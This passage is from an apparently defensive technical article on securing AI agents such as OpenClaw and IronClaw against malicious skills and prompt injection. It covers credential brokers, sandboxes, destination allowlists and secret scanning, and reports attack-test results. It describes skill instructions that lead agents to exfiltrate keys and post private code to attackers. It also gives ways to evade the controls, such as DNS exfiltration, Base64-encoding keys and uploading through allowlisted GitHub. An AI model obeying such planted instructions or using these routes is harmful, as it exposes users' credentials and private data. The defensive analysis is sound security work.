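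The rules must come from somewhere the model can't influence, or an attacker could get the agent to add Mallory's account to the list. Rules are also better at controlling where text goes than what it says, because it is hard to write a rule that detects whether a paragraph is private. A rule that let Alice's agent open issues only in her own repositories would stop the copy to Mallory's, but not the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, where the agent published private details in the user's own public project.

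Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent had read the public issues, it couldn't open the private repository. This would stop both versions of the attack, but it would also prevent legitimate work across two repositories. Alice would have to make an exception for such tasks, and the agent would be vulnerable to the attack during them.

### Human approval

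People can make some decisions that can't be reduced to rules, such as whether it makes sense to post source code in a stranger's project. In Ganesan's design, which he hasn't yet built, the agent's request for a risky action goes to the user's phone with a summary of what will happen. The user approves it with a passkey, a login that works by fingerprint or face. The approval includes a signature that covers only that action, so a hijacked agent can't use the approval for another.

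It is hard to get people to read approval requests. Claude Desktop, the app in the Invariant demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool use by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Ganesan also expects approval fatigue and leaves the question of how carefully people check to future user studies.

Approval probably works best if it is rare. Kenney and colleagues recommend it for actions such as payments, deletions and publication outside the organisation. Alice's agent could then read hundreds of issues without interrupting her, but would have to ask before posting to Mallory's repository. The request would need to show the repository's name and the issue's text. If it showed only that the agent wanted to create an issue, Alice might well agree, since she had just asked it to work on issues.

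### The broker as a target

A broker gathers credentials that would otherwise be scattered across many files and machines. This makes them easier to track and replace, but an attacker who takes over the broker can get all of them at once. Jin and colleagues call their broker "a high-value target". Encrypting the broker's store doesn't remove this risk, because the broker has to decrypt each credential to use it.

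Large stores of credentials have attracted intruders before. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 incident in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted apps. The company advised the affected users to replace those secrets.

An attacker may also be able to use a broker without breaking into it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a hosted service that permanently ties each credential to one server address and never returns the secret. But anyone with an API key for the same workspace can start an agent session that uses the stored credentials. If a company stored credentials for thousands of customers in one workspace, a thief with one of that workspace's API keys could have agents act for those customers without reading any of their tokens.

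Agent Vault creates a similar secret, a token in the proxy setting that identifies the agent to the broker. Code in the sandbox can read this token. If the broker accepts connections from elsewhere, a thief could use the token to send requests with the agent's credentials from another machine. Agent Vault also relies on a certificate authority to decrypt traffic. Someone who stole the authority's private key and could intercept the agents' traffic could impersonate any website to the agents that trust that authority. Infisical says it protects this key in the same way as the stored credentials.

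Programming mistakes are another risk. Bhinder warns that a faulty broker can leak a key, attach the wrong one, or let requests through when a check fails. He used Claude Opus 4.8 to add support for HashiCorp Vault to Agent Vault, then had other AI agents review the code on the assumption that it was wrong. They found a login token that the program loaded at startup without testing, and a database conflict that would have stopped the broker from starting and cut off every agent that depended on it. Neither fault would have exposed a key.

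Maiti's sidecar design gives each agent its own broker. An attacker who took over one sidecar would get only the credentials that its agent needed, unless the company had given every sidecar the same ones.

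## What a sandbox confines and what it lets through

A broker can keep a token from an agent only if the agent's code cannot open the broker's files or read its memory. If both run on one machine under the same user account, a malicious script can usually open the files, and on some systems it can read the memory too. A sandbox separates the agent's code from the broker. The operating system, or another program outside the agent's control, enforces the sandbox's limits, so they apply regardless of what the skill's author intended or what the model decided to do.

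### Files, processes, system calls and network

A sandbox can limit which folders code can read or change, and which other running programs it can see, inspect or stop. The limits on access to other programs help protect credentials, because a Linux program can normally read the environment variables of other programs under the same account, including any API keys.

System calls are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Linux has more than 300, and most programs use only a fraction of them. A bug in how the kernel handles one call could let an attacker take over the whole machine, so blocking unneeded calls leaves fewer bugs to exploit. Network limits determine which addresses the code can contact.

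A file limit that hid the agent's .env file would have stopped the rankaj weather skill's theft, as would a network limit that allowed only the weather service. Process and system-call limits would have made no difference, because almost every program reads files and many send web requests. Those limits mainly make it harder for code to break out of the sandbox.

### Five ways to build a sandbox

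The simplest method is to run the agent under a separate user account. The operating system then blocks the agent from opening the main user's private files, but the agent can still contact any network address. OpenClaw does not treat a shared agent as a security boundary between hostile users, so it recommends that people who don't trust one another use separate accounts or machines, each with its own credentials.

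Landlock and seccomp are Linux features that a program can use to restrict itself and everything it starts. Landlock limits access to files and folders. Newer versions can also limit which network ports the program uses, but not which websites it reaches. Seccomp filters system calls. It can block a type of call completely, but it can't filter calls by which file a program is trying to open, so developers often use the two together.

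A container gives code its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network connections, but the code still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. On Mac and Windows, Docker runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, which adds another barrier.

A WebAssembly module is a program in a portable format that runs inside a host program. It starts with no access to files or the network and can use only the functions the host gives it. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and simulated hardware. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Amazon's Firecracker can start a microVM in about an eighth of a second.

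| Method | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, network connection, and files that all users can read | Moving files between accounts |
| Landlock and seccomp | Kernel, and whatever the rules leave open | Writing rules that don't break ordinary programs |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders the user shares | Building and updating an image with the necessary software |
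| WebAssembly module | The host program's process, and the functions it offers | Existing scripts and programs often need rebuilding |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor, and any folders the user shares | Memory for a second kernel, and hardware support |

A microVM is the strongest of these against an attack on the kernel, but the skill thefts described so far didn't need to attack the kernel. The malicious code read files it had permission to read and sent them over an open connection. A container with no credentials and no network would have protected better against rankaj than a microVM with the user's home folder and unrestricted internet access.

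### OpenClaw's sandbox and its defaults

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, commands run directly on the host machine without approval because OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. It may be reasonable to trust the operator, but a downloaded skill adds instructions from a stranger.

The settings are much stricter once the user turns the sandbox on. OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists a Docker container with no network, a read-only system, no special privileges, and no access to the agent's workspace, the folder where the agent normally keeps its files. Tools get a separate workspace instead.

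The user also has to choose which conversations to sandbox. The setting "all" covers every session, while "non-main" covers group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the main chat on the host. Under "non-main", a malicious skill that runs in the main chat has the same access as it would without a sandbox.

Users may need to loosen these limits to run legitimate skills. Installing extra software when the container is created requires network access, a writable file system and administrator rights inside the container. A skill that edits a project needs write access to the project folder. A skill that calls an outside service may need an API key, and if the user puts the key in the container's environment, any script running in the container can read it.

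OpenClaw blocks users from sharing folders such as .ssh and .aws with the container, and it checks a folder's real location as well as the name the user gave. Users can't switch this block off, but it doesn't cover ordinary project folders, which may contain an .env file full of keys.

The result also depends on the tool policy, which determines which tools the agent has, and on a feature called "elevated", which lets approved commands run outside an ordinary sandbox. The command "openclaw sandbox explain" shows which limits apply to a session. It is worth running because a limit set in a file may not be in force. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Snyk demonstration of sandbox bypasses in which the configured boundaries were not enforced at runtime.

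### Tool calls, the whole agent or one skill

OpenClaw's own sandbox confines tool calls, the individual actions the model requests, such as running a command or reading a file. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* explains that the Gateway, OpenClaw's main process, stays outside the sandbox. The Gateway holds the credentials, connects to chat apps and manages the agent's sessions. With the default settings, a skill's script can't open the Gateway's credential files from inside the container.

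The sandbox doesn't confine the skill's written instructions in the same way, because they are text, not a program that can run in a container. A model that follows them can request any tool the agent has, including tools that act through the Gateway.

Suppose a skill for summarising contracts has a harmless script and an instruction to post each summary to an attacker's Discord channel "for backup". The script runs in a container with no network access. The agent reads the result and posts it to the channel through the Gateway, which has the network connection and the Discord token. The attacker receives the private text without any code breaking out of the sandbox.

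OpenClaw's default tool policy would prevent this example because it blocks sandboxed sessions from using the Discord tool, the browser and the tool that reads the Gateway's settings. But people often want an agent to send messages, and may allow it to. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent with the message tool can send messages across chat services by default, so a web chat can lead to a post on Discord. Users can turn this off or limit the agent to the current conversation.

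Text can also pass from the sandbox to the agent. If the container has write access to the agent's workspace, a script can leave instructions there for the agent to read later. OpenClaw can reload a skill mid-session if the skill's SKILL.md file changes. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

A sandbox around tool calls doesn't confine plugins, because they run inside the Gateway's process. They can use the Gateway's network connection and read credentials in its memory.

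OpenClaw's trust in plugins makes sense only if the user chose them. Versions before 2026.3.12 automatically loaded plugins from a project folder, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026). Someone who downloaded a malicious project could therefore end up running its plugin without choosing to install it.

A sandbox around the whole agent also confines its plugins and limits what the agent can do when it follows a skill's instructions. But the agent's credentials go inside with it, unless a broker keeps them outside. Docker gives instructions for running OpenClaw in such a sandbox with a language model on the user's own machine. The local model needs no API key, so there is one fewer credential to steal, but an agent that uses Telegram or Slack still needs access to those accounts.

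OpenClaw's cloud workers divide the work differently. A session's coding work runs on a temporary cloud machine, while the Gateway keeps the long-lived credentials and passes requests to the language model. The worker gets its own credentials for each job, which expire after ten minutes. A malicious script on that machine could steal little of lasting value, although it could still read the session's code.

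NVIDIA's NemoClaw, first released as a preview in March 2026, runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It uses NVIDIA's OpenShell, which combines a container with Landlock, seccomp and a list of permitted network destinations. Requests to the language model go through a component outside the sandbox, so the agent doesn't need the model's API key.

Descriptions of this isolation can seem to conflict because OpenShell is used in two ways. OpenClaw's current documentation presents it as an optional sandbox for tool calls, like Docker, and says that OpenClaw "does not need to be wrapped in one". The Gateway and its plugins run outside the sandbox in that arrangement, but inside it in NemoClaw's March design, so testing one arrangement can't establish how well the other confines a malicious plugin.

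Qu and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that NemoClaw and similar systems combine mechanisms such as sandboxes, scanners and prompt-injection filters without defining what the result should guarantee. For third-party code, they propose a requirement called Tool Integrity, under which a skill, plugin or script may do only what it has declared. An image generator could produce images, for example, but couldn't read the user's SSH key.

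This requirement favours a separate boundary for each skill. By default, OpenClaw uses one container per agent, so the agent's skills share files and network settings. With separate containers, a weather skill could reach only the weather service, and a calendar skill only the calendar. But both skills' instructions would still enter the same model's context. Somebody would also have to judge whether each skill's declared access was reasonable, since a malicious calendar skill could declare that it needed an "analytics" server.

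### Destination allowlists

A script that has read a credential still has to send it to the attacker, so the network is the most important of the four dimensions for preventing theft. A good network limit can prevent exfiltration even after the marketplace has missed a malicious skill and the file limits have failed.

OpenClaw's default Docker network setting, "none", gives the container no network access, while "bridge" gives it general outbound access. A skill that needs a single online service won't work with "none", but with "bridge" it can also contact an attacker's server.

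A destination allowlist is a compromise between the two. A strict version works like this:

1. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet and can connect only to a proxy outside it.
2. Code in the sandbox asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, such as a weather service.
3. The proxy looks for the name on its list and refuses the request if it isn't there.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy finds the host's numerical address and makes the connection.

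The fourth step matters because looking up a name also sends data out. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names into numerical addresses. A lookup for an unfamiliar name may travel through several servers to one run by the domain's owner. Data can be written into the name itself, and an API key is short enough to fit. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive the key even if the sandbox never opens a web connection.

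A firewall that blocks ordinary web traffic but permits all DNS lookups still lets sandboxed code send data out through those lookups. The best remedy is to give the code no general DNS access and have the proxy look up only approved names. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends limiting the rate of lookups. That would hinder the theft of large files, but stealing a single key might take only one lookup.

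An allowlist is also weak if an approved service accepts data from anyone. For example, GitHub hosts both the user's projects and the attacker's, so a script in a sandbox that can reach GitHub could use the attacker's access token to upload stolen files to the attacker's account. The proxy would detect only an encrypted connection to an approved host. The same problem applies to file storage, chat services and many other sites where anyone can open an account.

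A broker that replaced the attacker's token with the user's would stop such uploads, but it would not prevent a theft like the one from Alice, because her own account could post to places the attacker could read.

A short list of allowed sites is practical for a weather skill, but much less so for a research assistant that has to open whatever pages a search returns. Even a request to read a page can carry private data in its web address. For that assistant, it may be safer to keep credentials and private files out of the sandbox than to rely on a list of thousands of sites. OpenClaw's optional sandboxed browser illustrates the difficulty, since it doesn't support the "none" setting.

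### Attacks on six OpenClaw-based agents

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with two language models, as well as five commercial products based on OpenClaw. Their 205 test cases covered 13 types of attack, from collecting information about the machine to deleting files.

| Agent | Successful attacks (of 205) | Credential access (of 14) | Exfiltration (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |
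| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| KimiClaw | 84 | 2 | 0 |
| ArkClaw | 61 | 3 | 2 |
| QClaw | 113 | 12 | 12 |
| AutoClaw | 102 | 8 | 2 |
| MaxClaw | 33 | 1 | 0 |

QClaw, Tencent's desktop version, had the worst results. The attacks succeeded in 55.1% of all cases and in 80% of the exfiltration cases, with DNS, email and SSH among the routes. Wang and colleagues say QClaw's design includes a Tencent security sandbox that provides "strict isolation", but they don't report whether it was active in the tests, so the results can't show how well it works. The results do suggest that no effective network limit was in force, unless the study counted attempts as successes.

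The overall rates should be read with care because they include actions that are often harmless. For example, displaying a computer's network settings counted as successful reconnaissance, though an administrator might ask for the same thing while fixing a fault. QClaw did what was asked in all 14 reconnaissance cases. The credential and exfiltration columns cover actions closer to the thefts that worry skill users, although each includes only 14 or 15 cases.

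A low score isn't evidence of good isolation either. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenClaw's model from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi K2.5, successful exfiltrations rose from zero to three. A sandbox without network access would have blocked the same connections with either model. The increase most likely reflects which instructions each model would follow, and a cleverer prompt might change the result again.

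No exfiltration attacks on KimiClaw succeeded, but 84 other attacks did. Its website rejects messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path of a system password file. A filter like this can stop an obviously harmful instruction, but it doesn't limit what a program can do once it is running.

### Detecting an escape and preventing one

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also mostly measures refusals, although it appears to test OpenClaw's sandbox. The study ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with each of six language models. Three of the scenarios were attempts to reach files outside the agent's workspace. On average, 17% of these attempts were stopped, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, stopped only one of the three.

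The test was small, with three scenarios and six models, so 17% corresponds to stopping three attempts out of 18. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) mistakenly gives 17% as the average for all 47 scenarios. The six models' overall rates without added defences averaged about 45% and ranged from 17% to 83%.

The "sandbox" in this study was a designated folder. In the baseline tests, Shan and colleagues logged shell commands that reached outside the folder but didn't block them, so that they could see how the agent would behave. An escape counted as stopped if the model refused the request. The study therefore isn't evidence that containers or virtual machines fail five times out of six.

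The models did much better at spotting more obvious theft, with an average defence rate of 61% for credential theft and data exfiltration. A request for an SSH key looks suspicious, but one for an ordinary system file may look like routine maintenance. To recognise the escape, the model has to know where the sandbox boundary is and work out that the file is outside it.

Shan and colleagues also tested an added defence that checked each tool call against known attack patterns and required human approval for risky ones. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped 91.5% of all attacks, up from 83%. GPT 5.3 Codex improved from 48.9% to 65.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only from 17% to 19.1%. The checks examined one call at a time, so they could miss an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps.

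A sandbox applies the same limit to every request, so unlike a detector it does not have to recognise each attack. In a container with access only to the workspace, all three escape requests would have failed or returned the container's own system files, even if the model had not detected a problem. An attacker would have needed a flaw in the container or a mistake in its settings to get out. Shan and colleagues therefore recommend containers or virtual machines instead of relying on a folder boundary.

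Detection is still useful alongside a container. A skill that repeatedly tries to open files outside its workspace may well be malicious, and a user who saw those attempts in a log could remove the skill before it found something worth stealing inside the workspace.

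## The three controls combined in one agent

IronClaw is an open-source agent that combines a sandbox, an encrypted credential store and a broker, and can install skills from a marketplace. NEAR AI, a company that also offers hosted language models, wrote it in Rust as a reimplementation of OpenClaw. i-SCOOP's *IronClaw by NEAR puts security at the center of agent design* describes IronClaw as OpenClaw's idea rebuilt around privacy, isolation and control.

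Two designs share this name. NEAR AI released version 1.0 on 27 July 2026, and its *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (2026) describes the release as "a ground-up rebuild" with no way to carry over older settings or secrets. The public documentation for the earlier 0.x versions explains in more detail how a request passes through the controls, so the walkthrough below follows versions 0.22 and 0.24.

### One tool call, step by step

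Suppose a user asks IronClaw for the open issues in a GitHub project. The agent's GitHub tool is a WebAssembly module, and the user's GitHub token is in the encrypted store.

1. The model requests the tool. If the tool requires approval, IronClaw asks the user before continuing.
2. IronClaw starts a new instance of the module, which can't open files or network connections itself.
3. The module asks the host program, IronClaw, to send a request to GitHub. The host checks the request against the tool's destination allowlist.
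4. The host scans the request for secrets.
5. The host adds the GitHub token and sends the request.
6. The host scans GitHub's reply for secrets and passes it to the module.

The network security reference for IronClaw (2026) covers most of these steps. The order of the fourth and fifth comes from a diagram in the project's README, NEAR AI's *IronClaw*.

Approval may not apply to every tool. The reference lists it for the built-in "http" tool, which can contact any public HTTPS address. In *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (2026), NEAR AI promises explicit approval for "sensitive actions". Users can turn off the approval prompt for a tool by choosing "always-allow", an option mentioned in NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.1.0* (2026).

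The module gets 10 megabytes of memory by default and limited processor time, according to IronClaw's source code. IronClaw also checks a module file's hash when loading it, so it can detect changes to the file after installation.

The allowlist comes from a capabilities file that accompanies the tool. It can restrict the host, the start of the path and the HTTP method, so a tool could be allowed to read issues but not create them. An attacker might disguise an address as an approved one. For instance, a request to "api.github.com@evil.example" would go to evil.example, because the part before the @ is a user name. IronClaw rejects addresses that contain a user name. It also blocks "../" in a path, which could lead from an approved folder to a different one.

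The host attaches the token after the module hands over the request, so the token never enters the module. The host attaches a secret only if it is on the tool's list of allowed secrets.

### Scanning outgoing traffic for secrets

IronClaw can scan a module's request because the host receives it before it is encrypted. *Credential Protection*, a page about IronClaw's design, explains that the scan covers the address, headers and body, and looks for common secret formats such as OpenAI keys, which start with "sk-".

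The host scans the request before adding the token because a later scan would find the user's GitHub token in every legitimate request to GitHub. But this means nothing scans the finished request, so the scan can't catch the error if the host mistakenly attaches a token for the wrong destination.

A scan like this could have caught the rankaj weather skill, which posted the contents of the .env file unchanged. The scan is much easier to evade once the attacker knows about it. Base64, a common way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols, turns "sk-" at the start of a key into "c2st", which a search for "sk-" would miss. The scanner could decode Base64 before searching, but the attacker could also reverse the key, split it between two requests or encrypt it. An attack made only of text can use the model to make some of these changes, since models can rewrite a string.

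Like Zeph's filter, the scan misses secrets with no standard format, such as many database passwords. A scanner could find unaltered copies of these passwords by searching for the exact values in the credential store, but it would need access to every secret in the store and would still miss encrypted copies. Neither method detects private source code or confidential emails.

The scan also works only if the host can read the traffic. IronClaw 0.24 runs some jobs in Docker containers, whose HTTPS requests pass through the host's proxy encrypted. The proxy can check which domain a container contacts, but it can't scan the contents of these requests or add credentials to them.

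### How IronClaw admits and limits skills

A SKILL.md skill is text for the model, so the WebAssembly sandbox doesn't confine it. IronClaw needs separate limits for skills, starting with where they come from. IronClaw's skill catalogue searches ClawHub by default, so its users depend on ClawHub's screening.

IronClaw's source code limits a SKILL.md file to 64 KiB. Trail of Bits got its test skill past the scanners by padding the file with 100,000 blank lines, which this limit would rule out because the blank lines alone take up 100,000 bytes. IronClaw also allows each skill at most 20 activation keywords of at least three characters each, which makes it harder for a skill to activate on almost every message.

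IronClaw hashes the skill's text when it loads the file. This hash alone can't show that the text is the version ClawHub scanned, because IronClaw computes it from whatever text it receives.

The most important limit is on tools. A skill from a registry has the trust level "installed", and a skill that the user placed in a local folder is "trusted". While any installed skill is active, IronClaw removes every tool from the model's list except eight:

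- three for searching, reading and listing the agent's memory
- two for listing and searching skills
- "time", "echo" and "json"

The model no longer has the shell, the "http" tool or the tool that writes to memory. The lowest trust level among the active skills applies to all of them, so an installed skill can't get access to the shell by being active alongside a trusted one. If this works as intended, a malicious skill from ClawHub can't make the agent run a script or send a request while the skill is active.

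The developers argue in a code comment that a model can't call a tool it doesn't know exists, but a skill's text can name the shell tool. The filter only shortens the list of tools, so the protection also requires IronClaw to refuse calls to the tools it removed. Even keeping the list short has proved difficult. The 1.1.0 release fixed three ways in which the rebuilt version disclosed tools that the caller had no permission to use.

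An installed skill can still influence what the agent writes to the user. It could have the agent tell the user to paste a command into a terminal, which is how most ClawHavoc infections on Macs began. It could also have the agent read its memory and repeat private details in the reply, which would expose them to other people if the conversation is in a shared Slack channel.

The limit is also strict enough that people will want to avoid it, since it stops a weather skill, for example, from contacting a weather service. They can do so by copying the skill to the local folder, because IronClaw assigns trust by location and gives trusted skills access to all tools. A TrojanPony skill that someone downloaded from GitHub and put in that folder would be trusted too. The 1.0.0 release notes list skills as a feature but don't give their tool limits, so the eight-tool rule may not apply to the rebuild.

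### What the documentation promises and what the code does

According to the README, secrets are "never exposed to tools". This is true of the WebAssembly tools, but a container in version 0.24 could request decrypted credentials from the host, which it needed to do because the proxy couldn't add them to HTTPS requests. Each container could get only the secrets granted for its job, and IronClaw withdrew that access when it removed the container, but a script that had already copied an API key could keep using it.

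The README also says requests go "only to explicitly approved hosts and paths". Again, this describes the WebAssembly tools. The "http" tool relies instead on user approval and a block on private network addresses, and the MCP client connects to whatever address the operator has configured. Containers have an allowlist of domains, but it is applied through a proxy setting that a malicious program can ignore. The program can then normally connect directly, because the containers use Docker's bridge network.

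According to IronClaw's README, the user's information is stored locally and never leaves the user's control. This can be literally true only with a local model, which IronClaw supports through Ollama. The default model runs on NEAR AI's servers, and any remote model has to receive the text it works on.

The 1.0 announcement has similar problems. NEAR AI describes secrets as "single-use by default", but GitHub accepts an ordinary access token until it expires or someone revokes it. The phrase presumably refers to how IronClaw hands out a secret internally. The announcement also reports first place on three benchmarks, but these measure how well the agent does tasks such as scheduling meetings and filling in web forms, not whether it resists theft.

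NEAR AI also announced that every action passes through a single checkpoint. Ten days later, the 1.1.0 release notes described a new code sandbox as optional and "partly unwired". Its destination allowlist and shell command limits were in the software but not yet connected. On 27 August, according to NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.4.0* (2026), the company added a proxy that keeps credentials out of sandboxed code. The proxy is meant to close the gap that containers had in version 0.24.

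When the 1.4.0 containers run on the user's own machine, they keep their state between commands. The agent doesn't have to reinstall software each time, but a malicious script could leave a program behind to interfere with the next command. Users can also give up much of the isolation. A June version of NEAR AI's *IronClaw* README describes a "local-dev-yolo" profile that gives the agent access to the host machine once the user confirms.

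The developers' own security reference for version 0.24 lists five open findings, one of which they rate medium and the others lower. The medium finding is that, on Linux, the internal service that gives containers their credentials accepts connections from other machines on the network. An attacker would still need the random token for a running job, and the developers recommend a firewall rule. Another finding is that the service does not limit the number of requests, so a hijacked container could run up the user's language model bill.

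IronClaw also inherits flaws from the software it uses. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.29.0* updates Wasmtime, which runs the WebAssembly modules, to clear an advisory. A serious bug in Wasmtime could let a module escape the sandbox even if IronClaw's own code had no mistakes.

### Three malicious skills

A thought experiment can show what each control contributes. Dana, a developer, has an agent that works in a folder of private source code and uses one key for GitHub and another for a calendar service. Unlike IronClaw, this agent lets skills from a marketplace use all its tools. It obeys the instructions it reads, and nobody approves its individual actions. The three controls work as follows:

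- **Marketplace check.** The agent can install only skills that passed a scan, in the version that was scanned. The scanner recognises code that downloads known malware, but it approves instructions and uploads that look like ordinary setup or backup work.
- **Sandbox.** Every script and every tool runs inside it. They can use the project folder, but not the rest of Dana's machine, and can contact only GitHub, the calendar service and the model's provider. The sandbox has no flaws.
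- **Vault with broker.** The vault holds the real keys, and the project's .env file contains placeholders. The broker attaches the GitHub key to any request to GitHub, and the calendar key to any request to the calendar service. If there is a sandbox, the broker is outside it. Otherwise it runs under the same user account as the agent.

When the vault and broker are off, the .env file contains the real keys.

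The first skill is a PDF converter whose script downloads malware from the attacker's server. The scanner recognises the script, so the marketplace check keeps the skill out. Without the check, the agent installs the skill and runs the script when Dana has a file to convert. The sandbox then blocks the download, because the server isn't on the allowlist. If there is no sandbox either, the malware runs under Dana's account and sends her files and keys to the attacker. The broker doesn't prevent the theft, because the malware can copy the vault along with its key, or read the credentials from the broker's memory.

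The second skill, a calendar helper, contains only text. Its instructions tell the agent to "register" by reading the calendar key from .env and posting it to the attacker's website. The scanner classifies this as a normal setup step and approves the skill. If the agent uses a broker, the file holds only a placeholder the attacker can't use. Otherwise the agent reads the real key, but a sandbox still blocks the connection to the website, so the attacker gets the key only if both controls are off.

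The third skill is a project backup. Its script collects the files in the project folder, including .env, and posts them as issues in the attacker's public repository on GitHub. Many legitimate skills upload files to GitHub, so the scanner approves this one. The sandbox permits the connection because GitHub is on the allowlist. GitHub accepts the issues because the requests carry Dana's key, which either the script reads from .env or the broker attaches. The broker still keeps the real keys out of the stolen files.

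| Marketplace check | Sandbox | Vault with broker | PDF converter | Calendar helper | Project backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Steals files and keys | Steals the calendar key | Steals project files and keys |
| On | Off | Off | Not installed | Steals the calendar key | Steals project files and keys |
| Off | On | Off | Download fails | Reads the key but can't send it | Steals project files and keys |
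| Off | Off | On | Steals files and keys | Sends only a placeholder | Steals project files |
| On | On | Off | Not installed | Reads the key but can't send it | Steals project files and keys |
| On | Off | On | Not installed | Sends only a placeholder | Steals project files |
| Off | On | On | Download fails | Finds a placeholder and can't send it | Steals project files |
| On | On | On | Not installed | Finds a placeholder and can't send it | Steals project files |

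The project backup gets Dana's source code in all eight rows. As with the theft from Alice, stopping it would take a narrower broker rule or human approval of each post.

The "Not installed" cells are the least certain because they depend on the scanner detecting the malware and on Dana installing skills only through the marketplace. If either assumption fails, the PDF converter behaves as it does in the row with the same sandbox and broker settings but no check.

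The calendar helper's results assume the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who expected a sandbox could have the agent post the key as a GitHub issue instead. The sandbox would allow that connection, so the attacker would get the key in both rows where the sandbox is on and the broker is off. If the attacker expected a broker, the helper's text could tell the agent to open the vault and its key file with shell commands. That would work in both rows where the broker is on and the sandbox is off.

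Neither change helps when the sandbox and the broker are both on. The agent can't reach the vault from inside the sandbox, and it can post only a placeholder key to GitHub. This assumes that the broker, unlike Docker's experimental feature, puts keys only in the field a service uses for them.

The same is true of the PDF converter. ClawHavoc's attackers kept their Windows malware on GitHub, and Dana's sandbox would let the agent download it. The malware would then run inside the sandbox. It could post the project's files to GitHub, but those files would contain real keys only if there was no broker.

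### Which controls need each other

A broker needs a sandbox to keep other code away from it. The container proxy in IronClaw 0.24 is a small example. It can add stored credentials to unencrypted HTTP requests to approved hosts. It accepts connections only from the same machine but requires no login, so a malicious program outside the sandbox that found its port could probably send requests with the user's credentials attached. The developers treat the local user as fully trusted in their threat model, which is a common choice, but this gives the same trust to malware running under that user's account.

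A sandbox in turn needs a broker, because without one the agent's keys have to be inside the sandbox, where any script can read them. Only the allowlist then stops a script from sending them out. According to a copy of IronClaw's documentation, the default allowlist for its containers includes GitHub, GitLab and the package registries PyPI and npm. These are reasonable choices for an agent that writes software, but a script could use the attacker's account on one of them to publish a stolen key.

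Both controls also depend on somebody reviewing the access a tool requests. In IronClaw, a WebAssembly tool comes with a capabilities file that lists the hosts it may contact and the secrets it needs. When the user installs the tool, IronClaw adds the file's credential settings to a registry that matches secrets with hosts. If nobody checked the file, a malicious tool could list the attacker's server as an approved host and request the GitHub token for it. The sandbox would then permit the connection, and the broker would attach the token. The scan for secrets wouldn't detect the token, because it runs before the broker adds it.

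This kind of review is easier than reading a whole program because a capabilities file is short and a GitHub tool that requests access to an unknown server stands out. The 1.1.0 release made such review more important. Users can now install extensions from a link, including from private sources, and when they authorise an account with a service such as Google, the permission covers every installed extension that uses the account. An extension that seemed harmless when it had no access could gain it through a permission the user meant for another extension.

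The marketplace check depends less on the other two controls. It can keep out a skill it detects as harmful whether or not there is a sandbox or a broker. But it has no effect on a skill after approving it, so the damage from a harmful skill it lets through depends on the sandbox and the broker.

### Separation in a hosted service

Anthropic's hosted service for managed agents goes further by separating the model's reasoning loop, the sandbox for its code and the credential vault. The service's earlier version kept code and credentials in one container, which matches the row of Dana's table where only the sandbox is on.

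IronClaw 1.0 also puts a layer, which NEAR AI calls the guard, between the part that decides and the part that acts. On a personal computer, however, malware running as the user can often get the key to IronClaw's credential store, which is kept in the operating system's keychain or, if there is no keychain, in a local file. If Dana used the hosted service, malware on her laptop couldn't copy the vault, which would be on Anthropic's servers.

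The malware could still use her stored credentials through the service if it stole her API key. She would also have to trust Anthropic with those credentials and any code she gave the agent. The hosted design wouldn't stop the project backup if she allowed the agent to post to any repository on GitHub.

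## Whether the layers fail independently

Dana's table treats each control as either stopping an attack or not, but the usual argument for layering is about probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains this argument with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only if the holes line up.

The argument needs four premises:

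1. Each layer stops some attacks.
2. The layers' failures are largely independent, so an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
3. Adding a layer does not weaken another.
4. The layers are switched on and correctly configured.

### Layers that cover different routes

Each of Dana's controls stopped at least one malicious skill, but none kept the project backup from stealing her source code. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a larger case where layering helped. In multi-agent systems, combining four defences cut the success rate of prompt injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Signatures protected the messages between agents, a filter cleaned the text that tools returned, and narrow privileges prevented escalation. Anomaly detection caught some of the attacks that got past the other three.

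Most of these defences guard different routes, so only one layer may be able to stop an attack on a given route. Covering more routes is still useful, but it doesn't provide redundancy. A layer that misses 10% of attacks overall may miss every attack of one kind, and an attacker can use only that kind.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the layers' miss rates to calculate the share of attacks that get past all of them. In a hypothetical system with three layers that each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1% of attacks would get through, or 10 in 10,000.

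Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, and that each layer's miss rate is still 10%. Each layer must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks, and only about 0.015% of those get past all three. In total, about 501 attacks in 10,000 get through, 500 of them for the shared reason.

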